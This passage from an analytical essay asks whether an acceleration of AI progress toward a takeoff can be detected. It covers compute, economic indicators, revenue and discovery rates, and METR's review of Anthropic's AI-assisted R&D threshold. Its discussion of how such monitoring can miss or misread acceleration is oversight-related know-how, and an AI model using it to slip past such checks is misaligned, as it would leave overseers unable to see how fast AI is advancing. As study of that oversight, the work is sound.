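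Later models support that reading. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, the increase would have been several hundredfold. However, Sevilla and colleagues aren't confident in the division, because they chose the large-scale models by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards.

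Growth since then looks steady. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold.

### Why a live test on compute would be weak

The frontier series for compute depends on what developers disclose, and the leading developers now disclose little. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The lack of a larger known run could mean that growth has stopped or that companies have stopped publishing the figures.

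One of Todd's explanations for Claude Mythos's apparent leap in capability was an unusually large training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the model, guessed from Anthropic's overall chip supply that the run used 10²⁷ operations, roughly what the long-run trend would predict. But the analyst found no reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models, and so couldn't tell whether Mythos was above the company's own trend.

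Estimates this rough can hide a large acceleration. Suppose growth rises from fivefold to tenfold a year, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two. After a year, compute is twice what the old trend would have given, a difference no larger than the typical error in one estimate. On a log10 scale, the annual growth rate has risen by 0.3, but estimating it by fitting a line to five models spread over that year gives a standard error of 0.38. With nine models over two years, the standard error falls to about 0.15, and the change becomes reasonably clear. This assumes that the errors are independent. If analysts overestimate every recent model in the same way, adding more models won't correct the error.

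Chip sales are easier to track than training compute because developers don't have to disclose their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But quarterly sales provide only four data points a year and include chips for every use, not just training.

The leading developers' own compute can also grow faster than the world total for a while, because they can take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic's compute to outgrow the total in this way in 2026, but points out that this can't continue once they have most of the supply. In September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates for five developers, which it has to model from financial filings, outside analysts' estimates and disclosures of power capacity.

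Compute growth could also slow soon because training runs may stop getting longer. Their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. A slope-break test might then detect a slowdown in compute while AI progress as a whole was speeding up.

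### Capability can accelerate without compute

AI capabilities can accelerate without faster growth in training compute. Three of Epoch AI's four capability measures sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, although training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's speed-up and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it.

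Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they contribute 60–80% of AI progress. If the figure is 70% and algorithmic progress doubles in pace, overall progress becomes 1.7 times as fast even if compute growth doesn't change. Forethought's toy model of a takeoff holds the stock of computers fixed, so a test on compute would never detect the takeoff in that model.

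A test based on compute could also raise a misleading alarm, because more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Other developers had paused the expansion of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, partly because they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance and partly because chips were scarce.

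### The population explosion due in November 2026

World population is probably the longest-running test of a hyperbolic forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted this curve to population estimates covering about two thousand years:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years by their estimate, where the formula gives an infinite population. The curve was based on the idea that a larger population can cooperate and invent more, and so support faster growth.

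The curve did remarkably well for over thirty years:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, as birth rates began to fall in much of the world, and dropped below 1% around 2020. By 1990 the forecast curve required growth of 2.7% a year, but actual growth was about 1.8%. Population itself stayed on or above the curve until the mid-1990s, so an analyst testing growth rates could have noticed the slowdown decades before one comparing only levels.

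The forecast also failed because its mechanism broke down. More people may still have produced more ideas, but societies no longer had more children as they grew richer. The good fit to two thousand years of data did not indicate that this would happen.

### World output

In 2020 David Roodman, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, modelled gross world product with random shocks. In his model, output grows faster as it gets larger, much as in Ord's equation with r above one, but shocks raise or lower it, and later growth starts from the new level. The model gives a range of possible futures, so an analyst can judge whether a slow decade is surprising. Roodman fitted it to estimates going back to 10,000 BC, and in the median projection output became infinite in 2047.

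The equation produces the asymptote, as Ord's argument would suggest, so the fit isn't strong evidence that one exists. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter also objected that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, which Roodman left out to keep the model simple. The commenter argued that after about 40 years of relative stagnation, clustering alone should delay the projected explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. Population growth may also have driven earlier accelerations, and it is now slowing.

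The long record of world output helps very little with live detection. Its early points are rough guesses, often centuries apart, and an analyst monitoring output today gets only one new figure a year.

The economist William Nordhaus used a model of production to work out which other series should change before growth explodes. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considered an economy that can replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software. Output growth is then

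capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

Effective capital counts both the amount of capital and its quality. If the workforce is constant and effective capital grows by 12% a year, output grows by 4.8% a year when capital's share of income is 40%, and by 9.6% when it is 80%. If producers can substitute capital for labour easily enough, capital's share keeps rising and growth accelerates, even though technology improves at a constant rate.

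The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* quotes the settings of Nordhaus's main simulation, in which capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. When the elasticity is above one, capital's share of income grows as capital becomes cheaper relative to labour. Growth in this simulation took about 70 years to become explosive.

Nordhaus tested six predictions against historical data, mostly American. Productivity growth should have been rising but had slowed, and the stock of capital was falling relative to output. Only two predictions held. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and information technology's share of the capital stock was also rising. At those rates, either would take about a century or longer to reach the level at which growth explodes, so Nordhaus concluded that a singularity wasn't near.

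These results are good evidence that no economic explosion had begun before the data ended. The estimate of a century is much weaker, because it extends current trends in a straight line. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth is unremarkable for decades and then rises steeply, so a straight line through the early years would predict the explosion far too late.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has turned Nordhaus's approach into a regularly updated monitor. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes the Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 American series. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds measures such as interest rates and energy use. The lab assesses each series as follows:

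1. Arrange the series so that an increase points towards an AI-driven transformation. Convert shares to log-odds, which removes the limits at 0% and 100%.
2. Fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. Allow deviations from the line to carry over from one period to the next.
3. Generate an artificial history from the fitted model and refit the model to it. This accounts for uncertainty in the original fit.
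4. Simulate values after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and stayed level.
5. Repeat the simulation many times, and compare its one-year averages with the latest one-year average of the real series.

A real value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence of transformation. One from the 80th up to the 95th percentile counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Everything else is neutral. These were the results on 1 July 2026:

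| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labour productivity; growth in energy consumption; capital's share along the supply chain in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

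Total factor productivity is output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. The last two neutral indicators estimate the share of a good's price that ultimately goes to capital rather than workers, counting every supplier. A value of 100% would mean that machines could produce more machines without human labour.

If nothing had changed, each of the 12 indicators would have a 20% chance of reaching at least the mild category and a 5% chance of reaching the strong one. On average, 2.4 indicators would reach at least the mild category by chance, and 0.6 would reach the strong one. In the tracker, six reached at least the mild category, including two that reached the strong one. If the indicators were independent, the probability of six or more reaching at least the mild category by chance would be about 2%. The probability of two or more strong results would be 12%, and the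 probability of at least one would be 46%.

However, the indicators aren't independent. Output and productivity rise and fall together, as do electricity and total energy use, and several of the investment measures overlap. If the 12 series behaved like six pairs that always moved together, the probability of at least six crossing the lower cut-off would rise from 2% to 10%. The count also changes easily. In May 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) showed three mild results and two strong ones. Even if the indicators were independent, chance would produce five or more about 7% of the time. Each monthly update adds another opportunity for a false alarm.

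The choice of 2010 as the baseline matters more. Suppose an indicator has been rising by 0.05 a year in log-odds, and its one-year averages typically vary by 0.3 around the trend. By 2020 it would be 0.5 above its 2010 level, or 1.7 standard deviations, which is enough for the strong category even without any acceleration. Both indicators in the strong category fit this description, since the lab says each "continues its historical upward trend".

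The lab chose this baseline deliberately. Its theory predicts that capital's share will keep rising during a transformation, so it counts the continuation of an existing trend as evidence. This is a reasonable test of whether the economy is moving in the predicted direction, but a strong result doesn't mean that the movement has sped up. Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising well before the current AI boom. Without the two strong indicators, four of the remaining ten are mild. If the indicators were independent, four or more would be mild by chance about 12% of the time. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

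Tests of growth rates come closer to testing for an acceleration, but they have little power. Suppose output normally grows by 2.5% a year, and one-year averages vary around this by 1.5 percentage points. Growth must then reach about 3.8% to count as mild evidence of an acceleration and 5% to count as strong evidence. If growth permanently doubled to 5%, there would be only an even chance of seeing strong evidence after a full year.

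### Revised productivity figures

Economic statistics also change after publication. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February 2026 that AI was already raising productivity. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The estimate combined strong output growth with a downward revision of employment figures, which raised the calculated output per worker.

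In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) had initially written that the AI gains found in studies of individual tasks weren't yet visible in national statistics. After a large upward revision in March, Imas thought they had become visible. An analyst who ran the same test before and after such a revision could get different answers about the same months.

Brynjolfsson also cites a small group of "power users" who automate whole workflows with AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that they finish tasks in hours that used to take weeks, while many businesses still use AI only minimally. A large effect on a few firms can easily disappear in a national average. The tracker still rated labour productivity growth as neutral in July 2026, and Stanford HAI (2026), another institute at the university, called the national evidence "early and mixed".

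### AI revenue

Revenue responds to AI progress more directly than national output does. Todd prefers it to any benchmark because customers have to pay, so companies can't easily game it. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Part of that rise could come from a shift in market share. By Todd's estimate, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 5 and grows tenfold:

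| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 105 | |
| 1 | 350 | 50 | 400 | 3.8-fold |
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 | 1,725 | 4.3-fold |
| 3 | 4,288 | 5,000 | 9,288 | 5.4-fold |
| 4 | 15,006 | 50,000 | 65,006 | 7.0-fold |

Neither company accelerates, but the total grows faster every year because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. In logarithms, if the companies grow at steady rates g₁ and g₂ and the first has a share w of revenue, the growth rate of the total rises at a rate of

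w(1 − w)(g₁ − g₂)²

This is always positive when the two rates differ, so the combined series is superexponential for a time. A test that detected superexponential growth in the total would be correct, even though neither company is growing superexponentially. The effect is largest when the companies are equal in size, and it fades as the faster-growing one comes to make up most of the total.

The formula also implies that if one company grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, changing shares can raise the logarithmic growth rate of the total by at most 0.28 a year. In Todd's figures, that rate rose by 0.38 from 2024 to 2025 and by another 0.53 to early 2026. Changing shares can therefore explain only part of the acceleration, and at least one of the companies must have sped up.

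Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Annualising a single quarter magnifies any error in the quarterly figure. Growth of 2.7-fold in the quarter would annualise to 53-fold, and growth of 3.3-fold to 119-fold. Todd thought the pace was unlikely to last because Anthropic couldn't get enough compute to serve that much demand.

Anthropic's growth after it overtakes OpenAI should help distinguish between the explanations. If it keeps growing tenfold a year as the larger company, the whole field's revenue will have accelerated. If it had been growing mainly by taking customers from OpenAI, its growth should fall towards the field's average. Todd's total also excludes Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

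Data on AI revenue cover only a few years and are irregular. Private companies choose when to release figures, and they have more reason to do so when the news is good. The data can reveal a large change in growth, but they can't support a formal test like the PSY procedure, which searches over many windows.

The rental price of AI chips may suit that procedure better, since it can fall as well as rise and analysts can observe it often. Todd argues that the price should approach the value of the work an additional AI worker could do. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour in early 2026, and Todd estimates that it could run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability. A typical American white-collar worker costs around $50 an hour, so the rental price could rise a lot if AI could fully replace such workers. Compute prices historically fell by about 30% a year, but then rose by 30% in four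 months. A temporary shortage caused by popular coding tools could also explain the rise.

Spending inside AI companies is even closer to the feedback loop that could cause a takeoff. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* fitted a trend with breakpoints to OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, and reported that it had recently been doubling about every month. This is strong evidence of rapid adoption, but spending can rise much faster than the research it produces. Doubling every month would also mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, so the growth has to slow down soon, whatever happens to AI progress.

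### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should become more frequent. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in public records of discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible break date. They compared the records by eye, without a formal test. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that errors probably remain.

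Software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit, increased most clearly:

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8-fold |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11-fold |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8-fold |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5-fold |

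Detecting increases this large doesn't require a sophisticated test, but their cause is less certain. In the records, AI is credited with 15 of the 36 cURL vulnerabilities and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, but only 11% of those in Firefox and 1.3% of Microsoft's. People may not always report using AI, or they may be searching harder. The extra discoveries are also less serious on average. In one database, vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all vulnerabilities, although exploitation can take months or years to follow disclosure.

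Mathematics probably accelerated too, but METR found it harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that papers on arXiv didn't contain more results than before, and that output per author had risen mostly because papers had more co-authors.

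Lists of open problems measure importance better, but they contain too few solutions for a useful test. Mathematicians resolved 13 problems on Ben Green's list of 100 from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, researchers had resolved two more and half of a third. Even if that counts as three, the old rate would give about an 11% chance of at least that many in the same period. AI also helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. A test that gives every problem equal weight would greatly understate the importance of a result like that.

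Algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration in any of METR's seven series. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, without speeding up. A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible had received five contributions credited to AI, but they made up a fairly small part of the total progress.

This is the most relevant of the three fields for a takeoff, because better algorithms can directly improve AI. Secrecy is also most likely to hide an acceleration here. Companies have good reasons to publish mathematical proofs and the vulnerabilities they find, but keeping an improvement in training efficiency secret gives them an advantage over competitors. The flat public series are therefore only weak evidence about progress inside the companies.

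### Would GDP move only after a takeoff?

Some AI forecasters consider gross domestic product (GDP) a poor warning sign because economic growth lags behind AI capability. Businesses have to buy a new system, reorganise work around it and often build equipment before output rises, which can take years. AI research needs much less of this preparation, since a company can use its newest model internally as soon as it is ready. The abilities that make AI dangerous may also differ from those that raise output. An AI system might be able to disrupt politics or break into computer networks before it can run a factory cheaply.

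In a partial historical parallel, European powers controlled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't pick up markedly until the 19th century. Anyone who waited for growth to accelerate would have missed a major shift in power.

The usual reply is that if capabilities improve gradually, companies will profit from weaker systems first, so growth should rise before the most dangerous period. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used this idea to define a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which is close to the 20–30% that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses to describe transformative AI. Growth of 19% is roughly ten times today's rate and would meet every cut-off in the Stanford tracker.

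Even then, GDP might give only a short warning. Suppose AI services make up 0.1% of output and grow tenfold a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. Total growth is 2.9% in the first year, well within the normal range, and 10.7% in the second. AI's rising share of output would speed up total growth, through the same kind of shift that complicates AI revenue, and most of the acceleration would come at once.

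Financial markets could react before GDP rises. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher interest rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes the real interest rate in its tracker partly for this reason. In July 2026, the lab rated this indicator as mild evidence, describing the rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. Government borrowing or changes in monetary policy can also raise interest rates, so a rise in rates is harder to attribute to AI than a rise in GDP.

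## Acceleration thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies can watch their own progress directly, long before it affects GDP or interest rates. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include a threshold for how much AI can speed up AI research before the company must reconsider its safeguards. Anthropic has published the most statistical work on whether it has reached its threshold, and in 2026 it let METR examine the evidence.

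### What counts as an acceleration

| Company | Change in pace | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one | 2018–2024, in the 2025 version of the policy |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster AI progress | Historical rates |

The first threshold appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies it. The other two come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

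The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). This is equivalent to doubling the slope on a logarithmic scale.

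OpenAI's threshold is much higher. A new generation, for which OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example, would have to take only about four weeks. Because the faster pace must last for several months, a single unusually good model can't cross the threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds based on what AI can do. OpenAI's threshold is a research agent better than human scientists, and Google DeepMind's is AI that can replace any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost. OpenAI calls acceleration a lagging indicator, since models must gain the ability to speed up research before progress can accelerate.

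All three companies want to know whether AI is causing an acceleration. A slope-break test can detect that progress has sped up, but it can't identify the cause.

### How the slope ratio works

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found the survey evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Based on evidence that had appeared since the report, METR still agreed that the risk from the models at the time was very low.

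The slope ratio addresses the objection about partial automation, because it can detect faster progress even while people still do much of the research. Anthropic calculates it from the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds its internal benchmarks and models. Todd's best guess is that the AECI gives more weight to coding and to tasks that models carry out as agents. The calculation has four steps:

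1. Combine each model's benchmark results into one score, using item response theory as Epoch AI does.
2. Plot the scores against time and choose a breakpoint.
3. Fit one trend to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

A ratio of one means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of two means two years of progress in one. The ratio is therefore easy to compare with the policy threshold, but it can depend heavily on the breakpoint.

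Suppose an index has risen by one point a month for years. A new model then comes out two months after the last one and scores six points higher, which is about how far ahead Todd judged Claude Mythos to be. The next table draws a straight line from each possible breakpoint to the new model:

| Breakpoint | Points gained since then | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the new model | 6 | 3.0 |
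| 4 months before | 8 | 2.0 |
| 6 months before | 10 | 1.7 |
| 12 months before | 16 | 1.3 |

The same model can give a ratio well above or below the threshold, depending on the breakpoint. The ratio is highest when the breakpoint leaves the least data after it, which is also when the estimate is least reliable.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint, and nearly all of that range is above two. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, because the gains were "specifically attributable to factors other than AI-accelerated R&D". It had interviewed the people responsible for the advances, who said that AI had not helped them much, but it did not disclose what the advances were. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier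 model.

The timing gives the explanation some support. Anthropic's staff could not use even an early version of Mythos Preview until 24 February 2026, so most of the AI help in developing it must have come from weaker models. But outsiders couldn't check the interviews, and researchers may not know how much progress they would have made without AI.

Anthropic also reported that its technical staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, read literally, this would make AI assistance as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

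Even a true fourfold gain in labour might not double the pace of progress, because research also requires computing power for experiments. In a simple model, progress is proportional to labour^s when the amount of compute is fixed, where s measures how much labour matters. Four times as much labour doubles the pace if s is 0.5, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if s is 0.3. Even reliable productivity figures would therefore leave the pace of progress very uncertain.

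Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later in April, was back on the earlier trend line. This suggests that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, perhaps due to its size, since Mythos models belong to a larger and more capable tier than Opus models. But there could still be a lasting acceleration. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it would not have been included in a frontier series, and a smaller model can be on the old trend while the frontier advances faster.

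### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By the summer there was more evidence that AI was helping. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, researchers' total output must have more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

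How much extra code raises research output depends heavily on how important coding is to the research. If output is proportional to code^c, with other work unchanged, eight times the code doubles output when c is one third, but raises it by only about 50% when c is 0.2. The extra research output would still have to produce better models.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two"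 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed over a small difference in an imprecise number, but that difference determined whether the public report described the threshold as crossed.

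The August report also gives an example of what the AECI can miss. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the report, Mowshowitz noted that an unreleased model, Model 2, was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and hadn't trained it in a broad range of skills. A model like that could speed up research considerably while barely changing the slope of a general index.

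### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

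METR dated each model to the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and avoided the gaps and delays in public releases.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was then preparing to go public, which gave it a commercial interest in how investors saw its progress.

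These were METR's main results, with October 2025 as the breakpoint:

| Analysis | Pace relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, including other evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR changed the assumption about difficulty, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The slope ratio is therefore much less certain than the interval suggests, and the lowest estimate is close to 1, which would mean no acceleration.

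The interval also does not settle whether the ratio has reached two. If score errors were the only source of uncertainty, the true ratio would have roughly a 40% chance of being above two. A company would raise an alarm on this result if its policy were to do so unless it could rule out a doubling, but not if it required strong evidence of one. Anthropic's threshold would need to specify which rule applies.

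METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would raise the ratio even if the recent pace were normal. But many of the company's benchmarks are close to saturation, which could hide some recent progress.

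Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. They based this on the benchmark analysis as well as training metrics, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

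Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said they were commercially necessary. Naam called them irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

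Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Whether it had depends partly on the baseline. For the industry as a whole, multiplying Epoch AI's ratio of 1.85 for the break in 2024 by METR's 1.4 for the period since October 2025 gives a pace about 2.6 times that of the early 2020s. This figure is rough because it combines two indices, but it is well above two. However, much of the increase came with reasoning models in 2024, and few people think AI research assistants caused that part.

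### A jump, a steeper slope or both

A jump can raise the slope ratio even if the rate of progress is the same before and after it. If a jump worth four months of progress occurs halfway through a year of evenly spaced models, a line fitted to that year has a slope 1.5 times the old trend. A jump worth six months gives a ratio of 1.75, and one worth seven gives about 1.9. A ratio of 1.9 over a year therefore cannot distinguish a large jump at Mythos Preview from a lasting doubling of the pace.

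The unreleased models that came after Mythos Preview continue to improve faster than the old trend, which makes it harder to believe that the only change was a jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue for that explanation if only public models were considered. Anthropic's Haiku system card gave an estimate of about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to METR's 1.9. METR also considered these newer models evidence for a lasting change.

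A jump and a smaller slope break fit the data as well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. With the jump included, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Assuming that Mythos took ten weeks to start affecting progress raised the ratio to 1.69. Both ratios are below the threshold, but they come from a reconstruction of a published chart, and the scores have wide error bars.

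Model size also complicates the comparison. By dprkay's estimate, recent Opus models have been improving by 34.8 AECI points a year, compared with 27–29 for the Mythos line. If both rates continued, the smaller Opus models would eventually overtake the larger Mythos models, so at least one rate has to change. Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic trains them on the outputs of Mythos models, in which case their faster improvement would be partly temporary.

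According to dprkay, Mythos Preview could have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Such a difference in the size of the training runs would help explain both the jump at Mythos Preview and the return of Opus 4.7 to the old trend line. This explanation doesn't require compute to have accelerated, so it is consistent with METR ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

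dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026, and had reached about twice the old rate only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential growth in time horizons. But with so few models in each segment, the data cannot distinguish that pattern from one break and some noise.

### Did Anthropic catch up with OpenAI?

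nostalgebraist offers an explanation that does not require AI to have accelerated research at all. When the companies' scores are separated, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. The second break is visible in Epoch AI's public index, so it isn't just a product of Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

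OpenAI and Anthropic each appear to have sped up once. OpenAI's faster progress put it at the frontier, and Anthropic caught up after its own acceleration. On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning gave both companies a one-time increase in pace, and Anthropic got it later. The frontier is not moving about four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if the 2024 and 2025 breaks had been successive accelerations of the whole field.

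This is a strong objection to treating the slope break as evidence of AI-driven research. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's break, so a similar break at Anthropic could have a similar cause. The objection also fits the roughly straight line in Epoch AI's overall frontier since 2024. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's pace changed only months after it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up its reinforcement learning only later.

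METR accepts part of this account. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what happened during 2026, which the benchmark scores alone can't settle.

### The picture at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's pretraining loss figures show a much larger slope break than Anthropic's index. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The measure was log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't seen. It fell by 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

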